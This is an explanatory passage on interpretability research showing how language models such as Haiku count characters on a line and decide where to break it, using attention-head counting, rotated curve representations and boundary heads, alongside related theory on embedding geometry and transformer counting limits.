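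Their tests on years show that the best measure of distance between values may not be the obvious one. In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie in almost perfect order along a curve, but recent years are further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues got a much better fit, with a correlation of 0.99, by placing each year at the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Dates fitted an ordinary circular calendar with a correlation of 0.97, and the match for colours was weaker. This work assumes the link between the shape of the curve and distances between values, and does not derive it from text.

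Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, supply a derivation for word embeddings. These are simple models that give each word a single vector, learned only from which words appear near each other. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur close together, the association between the two words is approximately

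Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ))

This measure is 0 for pairs of words that occur together as often as chance predicts, and about 0.69 for pairs that occur together twice that often. Earlier work showed that the embeddings reproduce the leading eigenvectors of the table of these values.

Karkada and colleagues observed that for some groups of words, the association between two words depends only on the distance between them. April and May, for instance, have about the same association as October and November. This property, which they call translation symmetry, makes the table of associations for the 12 months a circulant matrix like the one in the example above, so the embeddings of the months are made of waves around the year. The table here is a measured property of text, whereas in the capacity argument it describes which counts the model would ideally keep apart.

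In Wikipedia, the association between months decreases roughly exponentially with the time between them, and this decrease determines the size of each wave. If the association falls by a factor of 2.7 over three months, the wave with two cycles a year accounts for about a third as much variance as the yearly wave, and the wave with three cycles accounts for about 15% as much. The slow waves therefore come first in a PCA. A plot of the first two components shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only when more components are included.

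A linear probe can read a value even from a curve made only of waves, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight ramp. Each added wave improves the approximation. For values on a loop, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best linear probe shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components it uses.

This account is consistent with the capacity argument. The statistics of text determine how large each wave should be, and a full set of waves would reproduce the smooth exponential decrease exactly, without any rebound. Ringing appears when there are too few dimensions to hold all the waves.

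Historical years do not form a loop, because they have a beginning and an end. Karkada and colleagues also solved this case and found waves, though not in whole numbers of cycles. Each frequency appears only once, as either a sine or a cosine. A rotation needs both at the same frequency, so their formula implies that a linear map can slide a shortened version of such a curve only approximately. Character counts also have two ends, so the exact slide in the 12-point example is an idealisation of what Haiku does.

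Karkada and colleagues compared their formulas with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of large language models, and found good agreement for months and years. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory gave the right broad pattern, with slow variation across the map. When they removed all direct information about how often months occur together, the months still formed a circle in the correct order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Many seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", are associated with the months, and these associations are enough to restore the order. Number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, could not restore it.

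In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, on artificial data with correlations shaped like a yearly cycle, a figure of eight or a sphere. With two or three dimensions, networks with a nonlinear step learned much the same geometry as purely linear ones, which behave like PCA. With more dimensions, such as eight, the geometries diverged. The wave account may therefore work best when a network has few dimensions. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) addresses concepts that form hierarchies, which Karkada and colleagues left unexplained.

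### Months, years and places, but not yet counts

None of these studies derives the character count curve from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues mention line breaking as one of the findings that motivated their theory, but they tested the theory on months, years and places. Bhalla and colleagues cite the theory as the reason to expect the curves they found in Llama-3.1-8B, but they did not test that explanation separately.

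The theory is hard to extend to counts. Months and years are words, so researchers can measure how often two of them appear together, but no word in the text stands for "42 characters into the line". A word embedding also gives each word the same vector wherever it occurs, while the count at "called" changes with the word's position on the line. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover how language models adapt to context. They give the example of "May", which can be a month or a verb. When a prompt makes the meaning clear, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain how.

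Wrapped text has a symmetry of its own. If both the count and the line width grow by 10 characters, the space left on the line stays the same, so the same words will fit. The probability of a newline should therefore depend mainly on the difference between the two, much as the association between two months depends on the time between them. This symmetry might be enough to produce waves, but showing that would take a new derivation. Researchers could also test the data account by training small models on text with different mixtures of line widths. If the account is right, the models should have differently spaced curves.

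Todd and colleagues came closest to running such an experiment. They gave Llama-3.1-8B further training on wrapped text and measured its count curve before and after. They trained a small set of added weights to predict newlines at widths of up to 150 characters, then tested the model at widths of up to 300. The average line-breaking error fell from 13.5 characters to 4.6, with the largest gains on long lines in texts with few earlier lines to go by. The curve changed far less, with an ideal helix accounting for 69% of the variance in the relevant activations before the training and 73% afterwards. Most of the curve's shape was therefore already there from the model's original training.

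## How attention heads build the count

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and a total can't be worked out from an average alone. Suppose one line consists of tokens with 4, 6, 3 and 5 characters, and another consists of the same four tokens twice. The first line has 18 characters and the second has 36, but the average token length is 4.5 in both. A head that gave equal weight to every token on the line would produce the same output for both.

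*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this duplication argument to show that transformer layers without positional information cannot count when input length varies. These layers can still compute proportions, such as the share of tokens that are commas. Marking a single position removes this obstacle to counting.

Chang and Bisk (2024) found the same limit experimentally in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*. They trained small transformers to read a row of 50 identical symbols and output the running count at each one. Without information about position, the models got 2% of the counts right, the score for giving the same answer 50 times. Rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding position, did not help. It changes the attention weights by changing the query and key vectors, but identical symbols have identical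 value vectors, so any weighted average of them is the same vector. When they put a special token at the start of each row, accuracy rose to 100%, even with a single layer.

The start token helps because attention weights have to add up to 1. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) showed this by training models with and without that requirement. The one-layer models had to report how often each token occurred in a sequence of 10 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32. Among models with at least 32 dimensions but only one hidden neuron in the MLP, those without the requirement learned to count, but those with ordinary attention did not. In ordinary attention, anything that all tokens have in common comes out at the same strength whether there are two tokens or ten. Adding a start token solved the problem. In one trained model with 99.9% accuracy, the attention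 on the start token varied with the count, so the MLP could read the count from it.

### The last newline as a reference

In Haiku, the reference token is the last newline, so the count restarts with every line. A reference token at the start of the document would instead give the number of characters since the document began.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the principle with a simplified design that uses a single head. Each token since the newline gets the same attention weight α, and the newline gets whatever remains, which is 1 − αj after j tokens. The newline adds nothing to the output. Every other token adds a vector in one shared direction, with a size proportional to the token's length. The size of the output is then

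α · (ℓ(t₁) + ℓ(t₂) + … + ℓ(tⱼ)) = α · c

where c is the character count. With α = 0.05 and the four tokens from the first example, the head produces these values:

| Tokens since the newline | Length of the newest token | Attention on the newline | Head output | Output divided by α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 18 |

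If the same four tokens follow again, the output doubles to 1.80, so the head's output now differs between the two lines. The average token length is 4.5 in both cases, but the total weight on the tokens doubles, giving 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 for the shorter line and 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 for the longer one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this product for attention in general. If one token contributes almost nothing, the head's output is the average over the other tokens multiplied by the share of attention they receive.

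The design stops working after 20 tokens, when the weights of 0.05 add up to 1 and no attention is left on the newline. At 4.5 characters per token, that is about 90 characters. A line of 150 characters has around 33 tokens, so the weight α could be at most 0.03, and each character would have a smaller effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues note that a model could instead cover long lines with several heads that start counting at different points. A head could also account for token length by giving longer tokens more attention.

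Keeping α constant is harder than the table suggests. A head converts scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If every token has a score of 0 and the newline has a fixed score s, each token's weight is

1 / (eˢ + j)

which shrinks as the line grows. With eˢ = 19, the weight is 0.05 after one token but 0.026 after 20. The output still rises with every token of average length, and there is no longer a sudden limit at 20 tokens, but each new token adds less than the one before. High counts therefore end up closer together than low ones. In Haiku, the features for high counts also cover wider ranges, and a shrinking weight of this kind could contribute to that. To keep α at exactly 0.05, the newline's score would have to fall as the line gets longer.

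An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention although it carries little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. A head can use a sink to output almost nothing when it finds no relevant token. The amount of attention on the sink also matters for counting, because it indicates how many other tokens are competing for attention. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports features in GPT-2 small, an early open model, that count how often something occurs by using the start token as a sink, including some in the first layer.

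### Token lengths in the embedding

The simplified design assumes that the model already has the length of each token. In Haiku, this information comes from the embedding, the table that gives each vocabulary entry its initial vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embedding vectors of all tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters. Three principal components capture 70% of the variance of these averages. On the first two, the lengths form a circular pattern, and on the third they oscillate. Token lengths therefore have a similar geometry to the character count before any attention head acts.

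The crosscoder has features for short, medium and long tokens, with overlapping ranges, but some common tokens activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the length of a very common token is partly absorbed into a feature for that specific token. If so, the model still represents the length, but a researcher who looks only at the length features would miss it.

### How straight outputs add up to a curve

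The counting heads are in the first two layers, layers 0 and 1. Gurnee and colleagues leave the MLPs out of their account because attention heads affect the character count representation four times as much as the MLPs do. If the two effects add up, their account omits about a fifth of the total.

Five heads in layer 0 perform most of the early computation of the count. Each attends only to the last newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum range. The switch point differs between heads, so each head is most informative about a different stretch of the line. Most also attend more to longer tokens. These patterns come from measurements of average attention, which do not show how the query and key weights produce the switch.

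Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each layer 0 head on the first three principal components of the count probes, and each head's output lay almost along a ray. This makes sense if the mix of short and long tokens is much the same everywhere in a line of text, so that the head's output changes mainly because it divides its attention differently between the newline and the other tokens. The output is then roughly a weighted average of two fixed vectors, which always lies on the straight segment between them.

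The curve appears when the model adds these outputs together. Take two invented heads that write in directions at right angles. Head A moves its attention away from the newline between the 4th and 8th tokens, and head B does so between the 8th and 12th:

| Tokens since the newline | Output of A | Output of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
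| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The sum moves first in A's direction and then in B's. If both heads switched at the same time, the sum would move straight along the diagonal, so the path bends because they switch at different times. With more heads and overlapping transitions, the path bends in more directions and its corners become rounder.

This is also why the model needs several heads. A single head applies a fixed linear map to an average of its inputs, so it cannot produce much more curvature than the inputs have. Gurnee and colleagues add that a single head's output does not vary enough to create the full representation.

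### Head L0H1, case by case

Gurnee and colleagues describe one of the layer 0 heads, L0H1, in detail. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over roughly the previous four to eight tokens. To find out what it writes in each case, they passed the newline's embedding and the average embedding for each token length through the head's OV circuit. They then compared the results with the 150 probes for the character count. The results fall into five cases:

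| What L0H1 attends to | Counts it makes more likely | Counts it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Recent tokens of average length | Around 40 | – |
| Recent tokens shorter than 4 characters | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Recent tokens of 5 or more characters | Above 40 | 10–35 |
| Partly the newline, partly recent tokens | A blend of the cases above | A blend of the cases above |

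When the head attends to the newline, the line has at most about three tokens so far. Three tokens usually have around 15 characters and rarely more than 30, so a count of 5 to 20 is a reasonable estimate. When the newline gets no attention, the head starts from an estimate of 40 characters, based on about eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces.

The last two kinds of output correct this estimate. Eight short tokens take up less space than eight average ones, so the head lowers the estimate for short tokens and raises it for long ones. In all four heads that Gurnee and colleagues examined this way, the correction switches from lowering to raising at a token length of about 4 characters, which matches the median token length of 4.

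They also give a general formula for such heads. Suppose a head attends only to the newline for s tokens and then attends back over at most r tokens. While it attends to the newline, its estimate is about s times the average token length. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the estimate is about (s + r) times that length. For L0H1, s is about 4 and r is between 4 and 8, so with an average length of 4 the second estimate is between 32 and 48, and the head's value of 40 is in the middle of that range.

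The aluminum prompt shows how rough these estimates can be. If each word, number and comma in "element with atomic number 13, also called" is one token, the token lengths are 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters. After "with", the line has two tokens and 12 characters, which fits the head's output of 5 to 20. At "called", it has eight tokens and 42 characters, so the starting estimate of 40 is nearly right. The correction depends on how far back the head attends. The last four tokens average 4 characters, which would change the estimate little, but all eight average 5.25, which would raise it.

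On a longer line, L0H1 soon stops being useful. After 12 tokens and after 25, it attends only to the last few tokens, so its output is about the same in both places. Heads that keep attending to the newline for longer have to distinguish these positions. Because all these heads count from the newline, certain strings that draw their attention away from it can distort the count.

### Refinement in layer 1

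The five main layer 0 heads already give a fairly good estimate of the count. Gurnee and colleagues compared the sum of these heads' outputs with the 150 count probes and took the count whose probe responded most strongly as the prediction. These predictions have an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers.

The difference is larger than it looks, because it would reduce the typical error from about 11 characters to about 7.5 for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150. The linear probe on the whole residual stream after layer 1 reached 0.985, but the researchers fitted that probe to the counts in a different way, so its score does not directly measure what the eleven heads leave out.

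Layer 1 heads also respond to the lengths of the tokens they attend to. They can use the estimates layer 0 has already written at those tokens as well. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the layer 0 count probes by the OV matrices of layer 1 heads and comparing the results with the layer 1 probes. They found that certain counts in the input lead the heads to write certain counts in the output.

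These inputs already lie on a curve, so each layer 1 head can output a curve too, whereas the outputs in layer 0 are nearly straight. Together, the layer 1 heads produce a more complex curve in which neighbouring counts are easier to tell apart. Repeating the computation appears to sharpen the representation from layer to layer. This description is less detailed than the one for L0H1, since it covers what the heads respond to but doesn't explain how a particular error from layer 0 gets smaller.

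### What theorems about counting cover

Theoretical work is mostly about a different task, counting how often a particular token occurs. In the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", for example, the count for "a" is 4. Yehudai and colleagues analyse how hard this is for a sequence of n tokens, a vocabulary of m tokens and d-dimensional vectors.

If the model's dimension d is at least as large as its vocabulary size m, each token in the vocabulary can have a direction at right angles to all the others. A single head that attends equally to every position then produces a histogram of the sequence, and an MLP of width d can read off the entry for the token in question. Yehudai and colleagues prove that one such layer counts exactly for any sequence length n. But large language models usually have far more tokens in their vocabulary than dimensions. Once m is at least 2d, some directions overlap so much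 that on certain inputs the histogram's error grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

A second method needs far fewer dimensions, only slightly more than the logarithm of m. The head attends only to tokens that match the one it is counting, so if there are 4 of them, each gets a weight of ¼. A marker on the last position lets the MLP read this weight and turn it back into 4. This last step is harder for large counts because their weights are so close together. The weights for 99 and 100 differ by only 0.0001, compared with 0.5 for 1 and 2. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a ReLU MLP needs a width that grows in proportion to n to separate such values.

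They also prove a limit for transformers of any fixed depth, provided that the embeddings, the attention weights that produce values and the slope of the MLPs stay within fixed bounds. As the vocabulary grows, at least two tokens must have nearly identical vectors. When N copies of one are followed by a query for either that token or the other, the two correct answers differ by N. A network with bounded slopes cannot change its output that sharply, so in the limit of a large vocabulary it is wrong by at least N/2 on one of the two sequences.

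Their experiments with small trained transformers agree with this. They used models with 16 to 64 dimensions, sequences of 50 to 200 tokens and vocabularies of 16 to 512 tokens. The error rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than guessing the average count. Models with more dimensions, layers or heads showed the same pattern, but reached that point at larger vocabularies.

Behrens and colleagues find that models can still count when the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions. Counts are whole numbers, so rounding can remove small errors caused by overlapping directions. They show that a one-layer model with a single hidden neuron can count perfectly if it has a start token and sharp enough attention, and that the number of dimensions it uses grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This construction assumes unlimited numerical precision, and longer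 sequences require sharper attention. Their models also attend to the whole sequence and have no information about position, whereas a language model such as Haiku cannot attend to later tokens.

These limits don't rule out what Haiku does, because counting characters on a line is an easier task. The heads have to add up token lengths, but they don't need to track which tokens the lengths came from. Two tokens of the same length can make the same contribution, so vocabulary size matters much less. Haiku also doesn't need an MLP to recover an exact number from a tiny fraction, because its heads write directly towards ranges of counts, and an estimate a few characters off is often good enough for predicting the next token. The theorems are more relevant to requests for exact totals, such as how often a word appears in a document.

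Chang and Bisk tested whether a learned count extends to larger numbers. Their models with a start token counted perfectly up to 50 but got none of the counts from 51 to 100 right, even though training had included the number words up to 100 in order. In another version of the task, each row began with a number to count on from, so training covered all the number words in use. A four-layer model with rotary position embedding, trained on rows of up to 50 symbols, then reached 99% on rows of up to 100 but failed on rows four times as long as those in training.

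Older recurrent networks did better. They process a sequence one token at a time and keep an internal state, so they can add 1 to a stored total at each step. One type, the LSTM, made no errors on counts up to 100 with a single layer in this version of the task. A transformer has no running total to update within a layer, so it has to estimate the count afresh at every token from the attention pattern. If training never included long lines, that pattern may not work on them. This is less of a problem for Haiku at line widths that appear often in its training text.

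### Combining the widths of earlier lines

Once a line ends, its length becomes evidence about the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents widths on the newline tokens, using features with overlapping ranges much like those for the character count. They had not expected to find the width only there. A similar group of cooperating heads seems to measure the distance between consecutive newlines, but some of these heads differ from those that count characters on the current line. This is probably because a newline is itself the most recent newline. A head that measured from it would get a length of zero, so the head has to attend to the newline before it.

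The main gap in the account is how the model combines the lengths of several lines. It might take the longest, or it might use a moving average that gives more weight to recent lines. In the Gettysburg example, the true width is 40 and the first four lines have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters. The longest line gives the correct width, but a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest line goes from 34 to 37, 38 and then 37.5. An average comes out too low unless another part of the model corrects it, because no line can exceed the width and most are shorter.

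An attention head could compute a moving average by giving higher scores to more recent newlines. To approximate the length of the longest line, it would have to give higher scores to longer lines. If each score equals the length in characters, the four Gettysburg lines get weights of about 0.002, 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and their weighted average is 39.6. Scores that rose more steeply with length would bring the average closer to 40, the length of the longest line. In one construction by Yehudai and colleagues, a second layer uses the same property of attention to pick out the largest of several counts.

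The two rules lead to different mistakes. If the next line ends a paragraph after only 12 characters, the moving average drops from 37.5 to below 25, but the longest line is still 40. If a document contains a 90-character web address on its own line, the longest line stays at 90 from then on, while the moving average recovers within a few lines. Researchers could test Haiku on both kinds of document to see which rule it follows more closely. It may follow neither, since later heads could compare the current count with the length of each earlier line separately, without the model ever computing a single width.

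## How the model compares the count with the line width and the next word

At the token "called" in the aluminum prompt, Haiku has an estimate of the current line's character count, but the lengths of the earlier lines are stored at the newline tokens that ended them. To work out how much room is left, the model has to compare the two, which requires attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between token positions.

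Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku compares the count with the line width inside the attention pattern, rather than copying the width from the newline to the current token and subtracting in a later layer. Certain heads, which they call boundary heads, attend strongly to the newline when the count is slightly below the width, and weakly when there is plenty of room. The amount of attention on the newline therefore indicates how close the end of the line is.

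The researchers came across these heads by breaking attention scores into parts. Queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream, so a score is a sum of terms, one for each pairing of a feature at the current token with a feature at the token the head attends to. Two features at "called" and three at the newline, for instance, would give six terms. When the team first did this, the top feature on the query side was for character counts of 35 to 50, and the top feature on the key side was for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters. Several counting features were often active at once, at different strengths, which made the researchers suspect that the features were pieces of a curve.

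### Rotating one curve onto the other

To study the comparison at every value, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width, as they had for character count. They measured how well the count probes' directions match the width probes' directions in the residual stream, then measured again after multiplying the count directions by a head's query matrix and the width directions by its key matrix. The head computes its scores from these products, so the second measurement shows which counts and widths it pairs up.

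| Where the directions meet | Best match | Largest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Width equal to the count | About 0.25 |
| Boundary head | Width slightly larger than the count | About 1 |
| Random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

A cosine similarity of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees, so even the best-matching count and width directions in the residual stream are close to perpendicular. The boundary head brings the two curves together until matching directions are almost identical. It also shifts one curve along the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Without this shift, the head would attend most strongly to the newline when the line was already full.

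The random head is a control. Query and key vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, and projecting many directions into a smaller space can make some of them very similar by chance. The random head shows almost no pattern, so the alignment very likely comes from the boundary head's own weights, though one random head is a limited control.

Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of vectors, which affect real attention scores. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each boundary head attends to the newline in actual text, at each number of characters remaining. The results matched the predictions made from the weights.

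The slide does not depend on a particular line width. A head that matches every count with a width 8 characters larger works for lines of 50 characters and for lines of 120. Gurnee and colleagues note that the same method also works for separators other than single newlines, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in a table, because the QK circuit can handle the distance while the OV circuit copies the type of separator.

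### An invented example with two circles

A simple invented code shows how a rotation can measure a distance. It places counts and widths on a circle at 2 degrees per character, so a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If the head rotates every count by 16 degrees, the count of 42 moves to 100 degrees, where the width of 50 is.

In coordinates, the count of 42 starts at (cos 84°, sin 84°), or (0.10, 0.99). The rotation multiplies this by a fixed matrix with rows (0.96, −0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), and the result is (−0.17, 0.98), which is the vector for a width of 50. The same matrix takes a count of 112 to the vector for a width of 120. In general, if c is the count, w the width and r = w − c the characters remaining, the dot product after the rotation is

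cos(2° · w − 2° · c − 16°) = cos(2° · (r − 8))

The match depends only on the difference between the width and the count, so it is perfect when 8 characters remain, whatever the width. Haiku's curve twists through more dimensions than this circle, but it allows a similar slide because it is close to a sum of waves.

A single slow circle is a poor detector, however, because with 30 characters remaining the match is still cos 44°, or 0.72. A faster circle would be more selective, but it would repeat sooner. At 6 degrees per character, a full turn takes 60 characters, so 68 characters remaining would look the same as 8.

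The head solves this by also rotating the fast circle by 48 degrees, which is again 8 characters, and averaging the two circles' matches. With 30 characters remaining, the fast circle's match is cos 132°, or −0.67, and the slow circle's is 0.72, so the average is about 0.03. With 68 remaining, the fast circle's match is 1 but the slow circle's is −0.50, so the average is only 0.25.

Attention makes the difference larger still. Suppose the newline's score is 10 times the match, and all the other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a score of 6. The newline's share of the attention is then as follows:

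| Characters remaining | Match, slow circle only | Match, both circles | Attention on newline, slow circle only | Attention on newline, both circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 68 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

With the slow circle alone, the head's attention is nearly the same with 20 characters remaining as with 8. With both circles, it has halved by 20 characters and is almost zero by 30. The rebound at 68 is a form of ringing. It does little harm because the head exponentiates the scores before comparing them, so a match of 0.25 gives the newline only 3% of the attention. Gurnee and colleagues also found ringing in the real heads' matches, and they give the same reason why it doesn't disturb the model.

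A one-dimensional code would not produce a peak, because the dot product would multiply the count by the width. With a width of 50, the result would be 1,000 at a count of 20, 2,100 at 42 and 2,450 at 49. With a width of 150, a count of 42 would give 6,300, even though 108 characters would remain.

This argument is part of Gurnee and colleagues' case for extra dimensions, but it is slightly too strong. If the residual stream also held a constant, a head could compute c − w by multiplying the count by a constant held at the newline, multiplying the width by a negative constant held at the current token, and adding the results. At any width, that score would rise as the line filled up, so it could serve as a rough signal that the line was nearly full. But it could not peak at a chosen distance from the line's end, as the score from the rotated curves does, and the model would still have to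 fit 150 distinguishable values along one dimension.

### Short lines at the end of a paragraph

The example assumes one width for the whole document, but a real page has many newlines, and Haiku's newline features respond to the length of the line that each newline ended. This is a problem when a paragraph ends with a short line. Suppose that line has 12 characters and the others have about 50. At a count of 4 on the next line, the two-circle code gives a perfect match with the short line's newline and a match of −0.21 with the newlines of the full lines. The head would indicate that 8 characters remain when about 46 do.

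Paragraphs in emails and scanned articles often end with a short line, so training would penalise a model that mistook that line's length for the line width. Haiku may combine the lengths of several lines before the boundary heads act, or other heads may correct the error. The rewrapped prose can't settle this because it has no paragraph breaks. A simple test would be to add short lines to the text and see whether the probability of a newline rises shortly before the next line reaches the same length.

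### Why the model needs several boundary heads

A head that responds most strongly at one distance responds equally at two others, one on each side of the peak. Gurnee and colleagues found that boundary head 0 in Haiku gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. The difference matters because " aluminum" fits into 17 characters but not into 5.

Haiku handles this with several heads that slide the curve by different amounts. Their responses overlap and together cover the range of distances. The researchers compare this to stereoscopic vision, in which two eyes see the same object from slightly different positions, but the heads usually come in sets of about three. Several layers contain such sets, with similar relative offsets.

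Two invented heads show how the combination works. Head A's output is greatest with 11 characters remaining, head B's with 17, and both fall by one twelfth of their maximum for each character in either direction:

| Characters remaining | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 17 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 23 | 0 | 0.5 |

Head A gives 0.5 at both 5 and 17, but head B gives 0 at 5 and 1 at 17. Head A likewise separates 11 from 23, where head B gives 0.5 both times. If the heads write in perpendicular directions, the four rows are the corners of a square, and each step of 6 characters moves the sum of their outputs by the same distance, which neither head achieves alone.

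The measurements in Haiku look much like this. Gurnee and colleagues used probes for characters remaining to examine the output of each of three boundary heads in one layer. Each output stays almost on a straight line. Head 0's output changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining, and again between 15 and 20. Head 1's changes most between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15, so both change between 10 and 15, where head 0's changes little. The sum of the three outputs is an evenly spaced curve in the two dimensions that hold 92% of the variance for characters remaining.

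The counting heads in layer 0 build the character count in the same way. The boundary heads' outputs are probably straight for the same reason, which is that attention shifts between the newline and other tokens. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted there must be others, because one head could not produce the curvature. They then found them, which is better evidence for the account than an explanation devised afterwards would be.

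Boundary heads differ in the direction they slide the curve. The researchers show one that matches each count with an equal width, one that matches it with a larger width and one that matches it with a smaller width. The last would reach a perfect match only after the line had passed its limit, but a head can be useful before its peak if its match changes steeply near the limit. If the invented two-circle head rotated by the same amount in the opposite direction, its match would rise from 0.37 with 8 characters remaining to 0.82 with none. The original head, which peaks at 8, falls only from 1.00 to 0.82 over the same stretch.

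The heads' combined output activates a family of features, each active when the number of characters left in the line is within a certain range. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall or other edge. The features appear about a third of the way through the model and don't depend on the length of the next word, so at "called" they would be equally active in the "tin" and "aluminum" prompts.

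In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads with the same kind of alignment in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study. The strength of such transformations varies between models. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) report that heads in Qwen3-4B rearrange the representation of code indentation far more than heads in two Gemma models do.

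### Whether the next word fits

The line should break when the length of the next word, ℓ, is greater than the characters remaining, r. The word therefore fits if

r − ℓ ≥ 0

Gurnee and colleagues print this condition loosely. They describe the decision to break the line as i − j ≥ 0, where i is the characters remaining and j is the length of the next token, but read literally this is the condition for staying on the line. A third version of the prompt shows why the case of exactly 0 matters. Element 14 is silicon, and " silicon" takes 8 characters:

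| Next word | ℓ | r | r − ℓ | Line length if the word stays | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tin | 4 | 8 | 4 | 46 | " tin" |
| silicon | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50 | " silicon" |
| aluminum | 9 | 8 | −1 | 51 | newline |

To see how Haiku represents the two quantities during this comparison, the researchers averaged activations from about 90% of the way through the model. They computed one average for each number of characters remaining, from 1 to 15, and one for each length of the next non-newline token in the text, also from 1 to 15 characters. In a PCA of these averages, characters remaining and next-token length lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The averages for each quantity form a curve that bends only moderately, perhaps because it represents 15 values rather than 150.

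The researchers then added each of the 15 vectors for characters remaining to each of the 15 vectors for length, giving 225 combinations. Both sets are averages of the same data with the overall mean removed, so each sum is a reasonable estimate of the activation at a token with those two values, assuming the two quantities contribute independently.

If both curves were straight, the 225 sums would form a flat grid, with r along one side and ℓ along the other, and a diagonal line would separate the points where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The real curves bend a little, and the researchers used a three-dimensional projection, so the boundary is a plane instead of a line, but it still separates the two groups. The rest of the network can therefore determine which side of the plane a token is on, and so whether to break the line, by comparing a single weighted sum of the activations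 with a threshold.

The layout matters because the residual stream adds everything together. If r and ℓ both increased along the same direction, the stream would contain only r + ℓ. A 9-character word with 8 characters remaining would look the same as an 8-character word with 9 remaining, since both add up to 17, although only the second fits. With two directions, a later layer can give r a positive weight and ℓ a negative one. Any two different directions would work in principle, even if they aren't perpendicular, but the closer together they are, the more easily noise in one quantity shows up as a change in the other.

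The comparison with the line width requires a rotation inside an attention head, but the comparison with the next word needs only a sum. This is partly because both quantities are now at the same token, so the model doesn't have to use attention to bring them together. The range of values is also small enough for nearly straight curves to keep them apart.

### How well the plane predicts line breaks

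Gurnee and colleagues applied the plane to real activations, where it predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen token that should precede a newline gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that should not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Two kinds of error lower the AUC. The plane comes from averages in three dimensions, so it misses any information that individual activations carry in other directions. The model can also predict the wrong next word, such as " tin" where the text has " aluminum", in which case the plane's wrong answer comes from the prediction rather than the geometry. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how much each error contributes. They could estimate this by labelling each token with the length of Haiku's most likely next word.

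An AUC of 0.91 is also less impressive than an accuracy of 91% would be. In an invented example of 1,200 tokens of wrapped text, 100 precede a newline. A classifier with this AUC might correctly flag 83 of those 100 and wrongly flag 17% of the other 1,100, or 187 tokens, so fewer than a third of its line breaks would be right. A model that relied on this plane alone would wrap text badly. The researchers consider linear separation only part of the explanation.

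The evidence for this stage also comes from fewer models than the evidence for the count. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) examines the count curve for 150-character lines in several open models, but it does not examine the break decision.

### Features for and against a line break

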